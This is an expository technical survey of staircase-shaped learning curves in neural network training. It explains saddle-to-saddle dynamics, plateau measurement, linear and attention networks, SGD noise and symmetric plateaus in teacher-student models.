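# Staircase Plateaus in Stochastic Gradient Descent and Their Link to the Structure of the Data

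## What a staircase learning curve is

A neural network learns by adjusting many numerical parameters to bring its predictions closer to the correct answers. A learning curve plots its error against the progress of training. On many tasks the curve falls smoothly, but on others the error barely moves for a long time, drops quickly, and goes flat again at a lower level. A flat stretch followed by a much faster fall is a plateau, and a curve made of several plateaus with quick drops between them is a staircase. Theorists studied plateaus closely in the 1990s. Plateaus still matter in practice because training stops when the computing budget runs out, so the final model lacks whatever it had not yet learned by then (Rawal and DeWeese, *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, 2026).

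### The parts of training

Four things specify how a network trains (Simon, Kunin et al., *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, 2026). The architecture is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x into a prediction, where θ stands for all the adjustable parameters, or weights. The data are pairs (x, y) of inputs and correct answers from some distribution. The task is a loss L, which measures how far the predictions are from the answers; a common choice is the average of (f(x; θ) − y)². The learning rule changes the weights to lower the loss, usually starting from small random values.

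The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so a step against it lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch, so each step takes little computation but is noisy. Online SGD uses each example only once, so at a fixed batch size the number of steps also measures how much data has been used for training. Theorists often replace the steps with gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), which is the limit of very small steps. They usually average L over the whole data distribution, which also removes the sampling noise.

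Gradient flow stops wherever the gradient is zero. Some of these points are minima, and others are saddles, where the loss still falls in some direction. For example, the loss ½(1 − uv)² is lowest when the product of the two weights, u and v, is 1. The gradient is zero at u = v = 0 because changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero, but this point is a saddle because raising both together lowers the loss. Near it, the gradient is about as small as the weights, so training that starts there is slow at first. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes near a series of saddles and slows down at each, which produces a staircase.

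*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) uses "plateau" to mean a set of zero-gradient points in weight space, which may include minima, saddles or both. In a learning curve, a plateau is a stretch of time, whether or not the network is near such a set during it.

A feature is a direction or function of the input that the network has learned to represent and that helps predict the target. In theoretical work it is often one direction among the d input coordinates, and the overlap between a weight vector and that direction measures how well the network has learned it. Statisticians use "feature" for the raw measurements, as Viering and Loog do in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), but "coordinate" is clearer.

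### One staircase in numbers

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a small network trained to compress six numbers into two hidden numbers and then reproduce all six. Exactly one of the six inputs is nonzero at a time, with a random value between 0 and 1. Each input can be drawn as an arrow in the plane of the two hidden numbers. During training, the loss often holds steady and then drops suddenly as the arrows rearrange.

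Regular polygons account for several of the levels. When five arrows form a pentagon and the sixth has zero length, the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.06874. Most of that loss, 1/18 or about 0.0556, comes from the sixth input, which the network reproduces as zero. If the sixth output becomes a constant 1/12, the average value of that input, the loss falls by exactly (1/12)², to 0.06180. If the sixth arrow instead grows and all six form a hexagon, the loss is 0.04819, about 30 percent below the pentagon's. A network in training only comes close to the exact values for these zero-gradient arrangements, but they show how the height of a step can correspond to a definite gain in what the network represents.

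### Phase transitions in time, in samples and in data

Researchers often call such a drop a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change of behaviour at a critical value. The term is precise only if one names the quantity that varies. In the polygon example that quantity is training time, since the data and the network stay the same as training continues. Chen and colleagues call this a dynamical transition.

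Chen and colleagues contrast this dynamical transition with a Bayesian one, which occurs as the number of samples, n, grows and involves no optimizer. The Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weights given n examples, concentrates in the region of weight space where nL + λ log n is smallest, up to terms they treat as constant. L is the region's lowest loss and λ measures its complexity, which is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. With few examples, the posterior can favor the simpler pentagon. As n increases, nL grows faster than λ log n, and the posterior jumps to the hexagon, which has the lower loss. Chen and colleagues propose that a jump of this kind underlies each dynamical transition. Their experiments on the toy model support this hypothesis but do not prove it in general.

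Training time and sample size are easy to confuse because the term "learning curve" is used inconsistently. Viering and Loog reserve it for performance against training-set size and call loss against steps a "training curve", while much of the neural-network literature calls both "learning curves". Research on staircases mostly puts training time on the horizontal axis. In online SGD the same axis can show both time and sample size, but the network after n online steps still differs from the posterior given n examples.

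A phase transition can also occur as a property of the data distribution changes. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained larger versions of the same toy model to convergence, with 10,000 features of which an average of E were active in each input. In a wide network every feature receives a weight vector of appreciable size, but below a critical width many features receive a vector close to zero. The critical width is proportional to E log(10,000/E), an expression that equals about 265 when E = 50. Raising E can therefore push the critical width above that of a fixed-width network. The fraction of represented features reaches 1 without a jump, and the result does not imply a sudden drop in the loss during any one training run.

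### Three meanings of sparsity

In the theory of staircases, a sparse target is usually one that depends on only a few of the d input coordinates. The standard example is sparse parity, where the target is the product of a few inputs, each +1 or −1, and the learner isn't told which ones.

Guo and colleagues instead use "sparse" to mean that each feature is rarely active. All 10,000 of their coordinates matter, because the network has to reproduce them, but only about 50 are nonzero at a time. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) apply the word to tokens, the units that a transformer reads in sequence. In their basic task, the target depends on all d coordinates of a single token in a sequence of hundreds or thousands. The network starts with its attention spread evenly and must learn to direct it to that token. A law for plateau length under one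 of these kinds of sparsity therefore cannot be assumed to hold under another.

### Measuring a plateau

There is no standard rule for where a plateau begins and ends. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of performance against training-set size, reports abrupt improvements in some neural networks, but it calls identifying such shapes "somewhat subjective" and includes no detector for them.

Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, identify plateaus by how fast the logarithm of the loss falls. Their network learns to imitate another of the same form, so its loss eventually decays towards zero and the logarithm falls at a steady final rate. They count the network as on a plateau while the logarithm falls at less than half that rate. They define the plateau's height as the median loss during that time.

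For their simplified model, Zucchet and colleagues defined the plateau as lasting from the start of training until the loss falls to 0.2 of its initial value. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, also used a threshold, on a task with K equally likely answers and a selector that identifies the right one. A network that ignores the selector cannot get its loss below log K, which is 3.0 for K = 20, so the plateau's height is known in advance. The plateau ends when the loss first drops below half that height.

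These rules measure different intervals. A slope rule leaves out any fast descent before the plateau and stops measuring when the loss starts to fall faster. A threshold rule includes the early descent and part of the drop. The difference is small if the drop is short compared with the plateau, but it is not always short. When Zucchet and colleagues repeated some training data more often, their transformers learned at very different speeds after the drop began. They raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4, nearer the initial loss of 0.5, to exclude the slow tail of the drop.

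Neither approach suits the polygon staircase without changes. Half the pentagon's loss is 0.034 and the hexagon's loss is 0.048, so a rule that requires the loss to halve would miss the drop between them. The slope rule requires the loss to go to zero, because if the final loss is positive, the slope of the log-loss ends at zero and there is no final rate to compare against unless one first subtracts the final loss. A single threshold also gives only the total time spent on all the plateaus above it, not the length of each.

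The exact threshold often matters less for questions about how the wait scales. Sahasrabudhe fitted the wait to a power of the dataset size at five thresholds, from 0.3 to 0.7 of log K, and the exponent ranged from 1.22 down to 1.12. The confidence intervals overlap, but over the experiment's range of 3,000 to 36,000 examples, a difference of 0.1 in the exponent changes the predicted growth in the wait by 28 percent. Chance matters more for any single measurement. Across repeated runs that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22 and 71 percent of its mean.

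The relative lengths of plateaus also depend on the unit of time. Zucchet and colleagues gave plateau lengths in the continuous time of gradient flow for their simplified model and in optimizer steps for transformers. When Sahasrabudhe varied the batch size, the longest wait was 23 times the shortest in steps but only 1.8 times in data processed. An optimizer that suddenly took longer steps could also create an apparent drop. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how language models that fill in missing words acquire syntax, tested this possibility by replotting the curve against the size of the weights, their distance from their starting values and the length of the path they took. The change stayed abrupt on all three axes.

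Logarithmic axes can reveal a plateau or create a false one. If the loss starts at 1 and plateaus at 0.001 before falling further, learning looks finished at the plateau on a linear plot, but a logarithmic loss axis makes the later drop visible. Yoshida and Okada suspected that linear plots hide plateaus in this way for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which networks seem to learn without plateaus. In their equations, smaller inputs made plateaus longer and placed them at a lower loss. The average input variance is about 0.11 in MNIST, compared with 15.9 in the Iris flower data, where plateaus are clearly visible. They offered this explanation as a possibility and did not demonstrate a hidden plateau.

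A logarithmic time axis can make a steady decay look like a plateau followed by a sharp drop. A loss that decays as e^(−t/1000) has no plateau, since its logarithm falls at a constant rate. Yet its value is 0.99 after 10 steps, 0.90 after 100, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. The same scale is useful when stages differ greatly in length. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) uses logarithmic axes for runs of two million steps, in which an early plateau gives way to slow movement near a good solution and finally to overfitting. A linear time axis could compress the early plateau into a very narrow part of the plot.

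The choice of score can also create a jump. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes an ability that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, largely because the score was all-or-nothing. A continuous score made the curve smooth. Loss is continuous, which is one reason to use it to define plateaus. In a recall task, Zucchet and colleagues instead measured the time to reach 5 percent accuracy, because the loss from random guessing changes with vocabulary size.

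### Staircases and grokking

Grokking is different from a staircase plateau. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes it as generalization that arrives late, after the model has already reached high training accuracy. The plateau in grokking is in test performance, whereas on a plateau in training loss the network has not yet fitted even its training examples. Online SGD removes the conditions for grokking because it has no fixed training set to memorize, and the loss on each incoming example, taken before the update, already measures performance on new data.

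Both delays can nevertheless come from slow growth near a saddle. Gning and Dohmatob's model has one weak but perfectly informative input of size ε, along with many coordinates of pure noise. With 400 samples and 360 noise coordinates, the noise weights settle quickly and can already fit most of the training labels. The coefficient on the informative input contains a product of two weights, like uv in the example above, and takes a time of order 1/ε to grow. Test accuracy improves only once it has grown. Without the noise coordinates, the training loss would be delayed too, producing an ordinary plateau.

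*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a related account of some grokking, in which the network first fits the training set with nearly fixed features and only later learns better ones. Gning and Dohmatob found that initialization, signal strength, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and sample size can produce similar curves through distinct mechanisms, so the shape of a curve cannot show which account applies.

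### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorem about a solvable model can show, under stated conditions, that a plateau must occur and how its length scales. For example, Rawal and DeWeese derive how long a deep network takes to leave its first saddle, assuming gradient flow, small initial weights in some layers and a nonzero average correlation between input and target. Gradient flow leaves out sampling noise, finite step sizes and adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Experiments must therefore test whether the scaling holds in a practical network.

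Controlled experiments can test it because the experimenter chooses the data distribution and can vary one property at a time. Even then, changing one property may also change another. In Sahasrabudhe's main series of runs, raising K also enlarged the dataset, and only further runs at a fixed dataset size showed which of the two determined the length of the plateau.

Observing networks trained on natural text or images can show that the loss drops abruptly and what else changes at the same moment. It provides much weaker evidence about causes, because natural data distributions have, as Simon and colleagues put it, "defied simple characterization", and no one can vary a single property of English in isolation. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking for quantities that change continuously behind the visible jump, building a reduced model of them, and testing that model by intervention.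 The measurements are easy to make, because an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training.

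## Why the loss waits and drops in solvable networks

### Two weights and one target

The two-weight example from the introduction is small enough to solve exactly. Call the weights a and b, their product u = ab and the target s, so that the loss is ½(s − u)². Gradient flow then gives

da/dt = b(s − u),  db/dt = a(s − u)

The product changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). Weights that start equal stay equal, which makes a² + b² the same as 2u, and the equation becomes

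du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is much smaller than s, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, and its growth slows again as it approaches s. The exact solution is an S-shaped logistic curve,

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where u₀ is the starting value. The product reaches half its target at

t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Two such pairs of weights, trained on the sum of their losses, are enough to produce a staircase. The table gives the timing for targets of 1 and 0.25, with both products starting at 10⁻⁶.

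| Target s | Half-way time | Time from 10% to 90% of target | Loss before the drop | Loss after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 to 8.0 | 0.531 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 20.5 to 29.3 | 0.031 | 0 |

Each plateau's height is the sum of ½s² over the targets the network has not yet learned, so the first plateau is at ½ + 1/32 and the second is at 1/32.

The weights change a great deal while the loss is flat. At t = 5 the loss has fallen by only 4 percent, but the first product has grown more than 20,000-fold, from 0.000001 to about 0.02. The loss depends on the gap between u and s, which hardly changes until u is a sizeable fraction of s.

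The target s affects the wait much more than the starting size u₀ does. Dividing s by four makes the wait 3.6 times as long, because s sets the rate of exponential growth. Dividing u₀ by 1,000 adds 3.5 time units to the first wait, an increase of only 50%.

### Parts that only work together

The loss plateaus because the network multiplies its weights together. A single weight w with the loss ½(s − w)² approaches its target s exponentially from the start, with no plateau, and at the same rate for every s. When two weights are multiplied, changing one reduces the loss only in proportion to the size of the other.

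Larger components can depend on each other in the same way. An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a sequence. Its query and key matrices determine where it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. If any of the four is far from what the task requires, improving the others barely reduces the loss. As each matrix improves, the gradients on the others get stronger, so the loss falls slowly for a long time and then drops quickly.

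A product of more factors waits longer. For L equal weights the equation is

du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

If every weight starts at 0.001 and the target is 1, a product of two weights takes 6.9 time units to get halfway, while a product of three takes about 1,000. The wait grows as the logarithm of the inverse starting size with two weights, and as a power of that inverse with three or more. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, derived the same difference for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Their result covers the escape from the saddle where all weights are zero.

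The loss can plateau even when the starting weights are not very small. Suppose the target is a matrix pqᵀ, where p and q are unit vectors in 10,000 dimensions, and the network's estimate is xyᵀ, where x and y start as random unit vectors. The initial overlap of x with p, and of y with q, is only about 0.01. The loss ½‖pqᵀ − xyᵀ‖² starts near 1 and soon falls towards 0.5 as x and y shrink, because an estimate of zero has a lower loss than the initial estimate. The loss stays near 0.5 while the small correct components of x and y grow, and then it falls to zero. The plateau occurs here because the high dimension makes the initial overlap small.

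### Linear networks learn one direction at a time

A linear network multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices, with no nonlinear step in between. It can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the matrices multiply one another.

The input–output correlation matrix, the average of yxᵀ over the data, largely determines what such a network learns and when. The singular value decomposition of this matrix pairs input directions with output directions. Each pair's singular value s measures how strongly the two directions vary together in the data.

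Suppose the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance) and the weights start out aligned with these pairs and balanced between the layers. The loss of a two-layer network then splits into separate two-weight problems, one for each singular value. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived the logistic solution for this case in 2013, as Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. Jacot and colleagues later described the path through weight space, in which the network passes a series of saddles and the rank of its overall matrix (the number of directions in use) typically rises by one at each escape.

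The two pairs of weights in the table are therefore equivalent to a linear network with singular values 1 and 0.25. The steps are distinct because these values are far apart. With singular values of 1 and 0.9, the halfway times would be 6.9 and 7.6. Each rise takes more than two time units, so the two steps would merge into one drop in the loss.

### Alignment while the loss is flat

Real networks start with random weights, which are not aligned with the data. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows how alignment can arise during the first plateau. While the weights are small, the network's output hardly affects the gradient, and the component of the weights along each pair of directions grows as e^(st), where s is the pair's singular value, so the strongest pair soon dominates. If the weights start at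 size ε, then when the component along the strongest pair reaches order one, the other components are at most of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the largest and second-largest singular values.

The ratio of the singular values determines how much the learning of one direction overlaps with the learning of the next. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and s₂ a quarter of s₁, the strength of the second direction is only about 0.00003 when the first one appears. If s₂ is 90 percent of s₁, it is about 0.25, so the second direction is already partly learned by then.

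Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, followed this process through the whole of training. They assumed whitened inputs and gradient flow, set the output weights to zero and gave the input weights random directions with a size proportional to √ρ. As ρ goes to zero, training separates into two phases with different timescales. In the first, which takes a time that does not depend on ρ, the network's singular directions turn towards those of the data while its loss stays at the initial value. In the second, the singular values grow, and the network learns a singular value s near

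t = ln(1/ρ) / (2s)

This is the two-weight formula with a slightly simpler logarithm. For ρ = 10⁻⁶, it gives 6.9 when s = 1. When s = 0.25, it gives 27.6, while the exact two-weight solution gives 24.9. The relative difference approaches zero as ρ shrinks.

Because of the alignment phase, a flat loss is poor evidence that a network has learned nothing. The speed of alignment depends on the gaps between singular values. The squared error in the network's k leading directions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2gt), where g is the gap between the k-th singular value and the next. In a large matrix with many closely spaced singular values, this gap can be almost zero, and the guaranteed rate slows to a power law, 1/t.

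High dimension also changes the shape of the loss curve. Martin and colleagues let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion, so the number of directions to learn grows too. In simulations with 24 and 96 input dimensions, the loss approached a staircase as ρ decreased, dropping once for each singular value. In the high-dimensional limit, these drops merge into a continuous front that moves from the largest singular values to smaller ones. At time t, the network has learned the singular values above ln(1/ρ)/(2t), and the remaining loss comes from the smaller ones.

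If the network has fewer hidden units than there are directions to learn, it stops learning new directions once all its units are in use. The loss then stays flat permanently, above the level a wider network would reach.

A sharp front requires extremely small starting weights. For one comparison with the theory, Martin and colleagues ran simulations with ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰. In the two-weight problem, the rise from 10 to 90 percent of the target takes 32 percent as long as the wait when u₀ is 10⁻⁶, but only 5 percent as long when u₀ is 10⁻⁴⁰. With larger starting weights, neighbouring rises overlap more.

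Under the whitening assumption, a single matrix fixes the order of learning in advance. But when inputs are correlated, their covariance matters too, and Martin and colleagues caution that the order may then depend on the path training takes.

### Why a wide network behaves like a narrow one

The explanation so far relies on singular values, which describe linear networks well but do not carry over directly to other architectures. Zhang and colleagues offer a more general explanation for any layer that adds up the outputs of interchangeable units. These units can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters applied across an image or signal) or attention heads.

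The explanation starts from the best solution available to a small network. Suppose a network with one unit has reached its lowest possible loss and then gains a second unit whose weights are all zero. The network computes the same function as before, and the gradient is still zero. The new unit's output weight gets no gradient because the unit produces no signal, and its input weights get none because the output weight is zero.

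Zhang and colleagues call such a point an embedded fixed point and extend a construction that Fukumizu and Amari discovered in 2000. Under mild conditions it is a saddle of the larger network's loss, because the loss would fall if the new unit's weights grew together. The second plateau in the two-target example lies near an embedded fixed point where the first product equals 1 and the second pair of weights is zero.

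The path between saddles depends on invariant manifolds. An invariant manifold is a smooth set of weight values that gradient flow never leaves if it starts there. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero, provided its output is then zero. In ReLU networks, two neurons whose weights are proportional by a positive factor stay proportional. In linear networks, any linear dependence among the neurons persists.

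On such a manifold, a wide network can compute only what a narrower one could. The effective width is the number of units the narrower network would need. On a plateau, the network is near a saddle with some effective width h. It leaves the saddle close to a manifold of effective width h + 1 and follows that manifold to a fixed point, which is the next saddle if h + 1 units are still too few to fit the data. The loss drops as the network moves and flattens when it arrives. Each step of the staircase corresponds to one more effective unit, or a few if they grow together.

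Zhang and colleagues proved that the embedded fixed points and the invariant manifolds exist for any training set, including in deep networks. They analysed whether training stays close enough to the manifolds to visit the saddles for two-layer networks near small starting weights, and relied on heuristic arguments and simulations for the rest. They also do not know whether their list of fixed points is complete. If it is incomplete, a plateau alone does not show that the network is computing a function that a narrower network could compute.

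### Waits caused by the data and waits caused by initialization

A network stays near a manifold of low effective width only if one part of it grows much faster than the rest. In linear networks, the data causes this difference, because directions with larger singular values grow faster. Every hidden unit turns towards the same leading direction, so the first-layer weights have rank one on the plateau after the first drop, even if hundreds of units are active.

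In linear self-attention, which is attention without the usual softmax normalization, the starting weights can do it instead. A head's output is proportional to the product of its value, key and query weights. With three factors, the growth of each head resembles

dv/dt = v²,  with solution v(t) = 1 / (1/v₀ − t)

Under this equation, a small initial lead becomes a large one. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still at 0.083. Under the exponential growth of a linear network, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1. One head therefore grows while the others remain small, and the loss then plateaus again until the next head grows.

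The two causes produce different patterns in the weights. When the data separates the timescales, many units share a few directions, whereas when initialization separates them, a few units have large weights and the rest stay near zero. The loss curve alone does not provide evidence of which cause is at work, but the weights during a plateau can.

### Tests of width, spectrum and initialization

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions about width. If a linear network already has enough units to learn every direction, adding more should have little effect on its loss curve, because the data determines the growth rates. In linear attention, adding heads gives more random starting values with smaller gaps between neighbouring ones, so each head should follow the last sooner and the plateaus should be shorter. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues matched both predictions.

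To test the effect of the data, they gave the correlation matrix three singular values that followed a power law, n^(−κ) for n = 1, 2 and 3, scaled to sum to 1. A smaller κ brings the values closer together. With κ = 1 the values are about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, and with κ = 0 all three are one third.

At κ = 0, where the singular values are equal, the linear network kept its initial plateau but lost the later ones. No direction could outgrow the others, so the network learned all three at once and skipped the saddles at which it would have learned only one or two. For products that start at 10⁻⁶, the two-weight formula gives three drops at approximately 12, 23 and 33 time units when κ = 1, and a single drop at approximately 19 when κ = 0. The first drop comes later at κ = 0 because the largest singular value is smaller.

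Linear attention still had later plateaus at κ = 0, but they were shorter. Its heads started with different weights, which was enough to make them learn one after another even though the three directions were equally strong in the data. A staircase in the loss therefore does not imply that the data has a matching series of distinct strengths.

Larger random starting weights gradually shortened the plateaus in both kinds of network. In the two-target example, if both products start at 0.01 instead of 10⁻⁶, the half-way times become 2.3 and 6.4. The second product reaches 10 percent of its target at about t = 2.0, before the first reaches 90 percent of its own at t = 3.4, so no flat stretch separates the two rises. The network still learns the stronger target first. Zhang and colleagues also found that at intermediate starting sizes, plateaus were faint but the solutions still became more complex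 in roughly the usual order.

The structure of the starting weights matters as well as their size. In one test, Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large, low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation, which put the networks near an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell exponentially at first, without a plateau, then showed plateaus and S-shaped drops.

When the starting rank was exactly what the task required, the loss fell quickly and exponentially in a single drop, and the network still ended with the same kind of low-rank solution. This test shows that a network can learn features without a plateau, although theorists often take an exponential loss curve as a sign of lazy learning, in which the weights barely move and the network keeps the features it started with.

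Zhang and colleagues also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks, with 1,000 hidden units and starting weights of about 10⁻⁶, to tell apart pairs of MNIST digits. The loss curves had clear plateaus, and each of the two abrupt drops coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first-layer weights. The middle plateau was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish. For the linear network, the singular value that governs this plateau was 3.90 for the pair 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, while the value for the first plateau differed much less (4.20 and 4.62).

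The result on real images fits the theory, but it depends on starting weights far smaller than usual. Yoshida and Okada suspected that linear plots make plateaus on MNIST easy to miss. The result suggests that the plateaus may also be too short to see with ordinary starting weights.

### Networks that depart from the pattern

Networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, follow only the start of the pattern. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network with small starting weights first behaves like a linear network, and its first-layer weights become nearly rank one. This would keep a linear network close to an invariant manifold, but it does not keep a tanh network there, because tanh(2z) is not twice tanh(z), and neurons with proportional weights do not stay proportional once the weights are large. Nothing then guides the network towards the saddle with one effective unit. In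 simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the theory accounted for the early weights but could not predict what happened after the first drop.

Changing the activation function slightly, to z·tanh(z), restores the pattern. Each neuron's output near zero is then proportional to z², and neurons start growing rapidly one at a time, as attention heads do. In simulations, such a network moved from saddle to saddle. Its behaviour depends on the first nonzero term in the expansion of the activation function around zero weights, provided that this term correlates with the target.

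Large random starting weights also prevent the pattern, because they almost never lie near an invariant manifold of low effective width. The network then has no series of simple solutions to pass through, and its loss generally falls without the plateaus of saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

A network also has no intermediate saddles if a single unit can fit the data as well as the architecture allows. For example, when a linear network with one output is trained from small weights, its loss has an initial plateau but no later ones, however many inputs the network has. Linear attention that merges the key and query weights into one matrix behaves the same way.

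Deeper networks are harder to analyse. Zhang and colleagues found saddle-to-saddle dynamics in simulations of several deeper architectures, but their analysis of the training path covers only two-layer networks. They also found that skip connections, which carry a signal past some layers, sped up learning in four-layer networks with small starting weights. The weights in the skipped layers could stay near zero while the others grew, so fewer layers had to grow together. A network whose connection skipped two layers behaved much like a two-layer network.

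Bantzis and colleagues proved a result for deep ReLU networks that covers only the first escape, from the saddle at zero. Near this saddle, the direction of the weight vector changes much faster than its length. The vector settles on an escape direction and then grows along it. In the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank one. The second singular value of layer ℓ is at most of order ℓ^(−1/4) times the first, so the bound tightens slowly with depth.

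The early layers can have higher rank, and Bantzis and colleagues constructed a simple dataset for which the first layer has rank two. A deep ReLU network can therefore leave its first plateau with a more complicated structure than a linear network, whose layers all have rank one at that point if the largest singular value is unique. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later escapes raise a suitably defined rank step by step.

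### The effect of SGD noise

All these results use gradient flow or full gradients, except the MNIST experiment, which used batches of 64 images. In these networks, SGD noise is weakest near the saddles where the loss plateaus, so it may do less than expected to push the network off a saddle and shorten the plateau.

In the two-weight case, the loss for one example with input x and answer y is ½(y − abx)². Its gradient with respect to a is −bx(y − abx), which is proportional to b, and its gradient with respect to b is likewise proportional to a. When both weights are close to zero, every example therefore gives a gradient close to zero, so it makes little difference which examples SGD draws.

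Corlouer and colleagues worked out the noise for deep linear networks with whitened Gaussian inputs. They modelled online SGD as a continuous random process and assumed that the weights stay aligned with the data and balanced between layers. Each singular value s then has its own equation for the amount u that the network has learned of it. In a network with L layers, the variance of the noise in u is proportional to

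(η/B) L² (2(s − u)² + q²) u^(4 − 4/L)

where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and q² the variance of any random error in the answers. If the answers contain no error, the noise vanishes both at u = 0 and at u = s. It peaks in between, at u = s/2 for two layers and u = 0.6s for four.

Corlouer and colleagues describe the peak as a predictor of when the network will finish learning a feature, and in their experiments it came before that point. But it gives little warning of the drop in loss. In a two-layer network, the peak comes when the network has learned half of the singular value, and by then the loss is already falling quickly. Errors in the answers can also hide the peak. The formula for a two-layer network has no peak before the feature is fully learned if q² is greater than s²/4, so the weakest features lose their peaks first as q grows.

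In experiments with a six-layer linear network and five singular values, gradient descent and SGD both produced plateaus and learned the values from largest to smallest. SGD took longer to learn them, so the noise changed the length of the plateaus but not the order of learning. The order also stayed the same when the weights were not perfectly aligned or balanced.

The continuous model predicts the speed of learning less reliably. In one comparison, actual SGD took about 200 time units to learn all the singular values, while a simulation of the continuous model took about 30. The model can therefore describe the order of learning and the rise and fall of the noise, but it does not quantitatively predict how long SGD stays on a plateau.

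## Plateaus from interchangeable neurons

Training can stall even when every neuron is active and has sizeable weights. If all the neurons compute nearly the same function, the network can do little more than a single neuron could, and its loss stays flat until the neurons become different. Theorists call this a symmetric plateau.

### A teacher and a student

The experiments use a teacher–student set-up. A fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. Because the experimenter knows the teacher's weights, they can measure how closely each student neuron matches each teacher neuron at any point in training.

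Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied networks that simply add up the outputs of their hidden neurons. With h neurons, the student computes

f(x) = g(w₁·x) + … + g(w_h·x)

where g(z) = erf(z/√2) is an S-shaped function similar to tanh. In the simplest case the teacher also has h neurons, and its weight vectors b₁, …, b_h have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The inputs have d independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The student learns by online SGD on the loss ½(y − f(x))².

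The student has hd weights, but its average loss depends on them only through two sets of overlaps:

R_ij = w_i·b_j,  Q_ik = w_i·w_k

The input affects the two networks only through the sums w_i·x and b_j·x. When d is large, these sums follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and their covariances, which are the overlaps, determine that distribution completely. The randomness of individual examples also averages out as d grows, so the overlaps follow ordinary differential equations. For R the equation is

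dR_ij/dα = η ⟨(y − f(x)) g′(w_i·x) (b_j·x)⟩

Here the angle brackets mean an average over inputs, and α is the number of examples divided by d. The equation for Q has a similar form, plus an η² term from the noise of single-example steps. For three neurons, nine values of R and six of Q replace 3d weights.

### Why the neurons first become alike

A random student vector is almost at right angles to every teacher vector in high dimension, so each R_ij starts at a size of order 1/√d. *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, a companion paper by Saad and Solla, gives the averages in closed form. When the overlaps are near zero, the formula reduces to

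dR_ij/dα ≈ 0.45 η / √(1 + Q_ii)

The right-hand side does not depend on j. Each student neuron therefore turns towards all the teacher neurons at the same speed, and so towards their sum.

For small learning rates, the neurons settle into a state in which every R equals 1/√(h(2h − 1)) and every Q equals 1/(2h − 1). With three neurons these values are 0.26 and 0.2, and each student vector points along b₁ + b₂ + b₃. The loss at this point is

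(h/π) (π/6 − h arcsin(1/(2h)))

which is 0.0203 for three neurons. A student that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5, so about 96 percent of that loss disappears before any student neuron has picked out a particular teacher neuron.

The gradient is zero in the symmetric state because the neurons already share the best weight vector that identical neurons can have, and identical neurons receive identical gradients. The state is nevertheless a saddle. Suppose each student neuron increases its overlap with a different teacher neuron by a small amount δ and reduces its overlap with each of the others by δ/(h − 1). Its alignment with the sum of the teacher vectors stays the same, and to first order so does the loss. But Saad and Solla showed that δ grows as e^(ηα/τ), with

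τ = (π/2h) (2h − 1)^(1/2) (2h + 1)^(3/2)

This is 21.7 for three neurons and approaches 2πh for large h. Once δ is no longer negligible, each student neuron specializes in one teacher neuron, its overlaps with the other teacher neurons decay, and the loss falls to zero.

### How long the symmetry lasts

Exponential growth from a starting asymmetry δ₀ takes about (τ/η) ln(1/δ₀), plus a constant. Saad and Solla drew their initial overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹² and used a learning rate of 0.1. At the rate they derived, growth to 0.26 takes about 5,700 units of α from 10⁻¹², but about 700 from 0.01, a typical initial overlap when d is 10,000.

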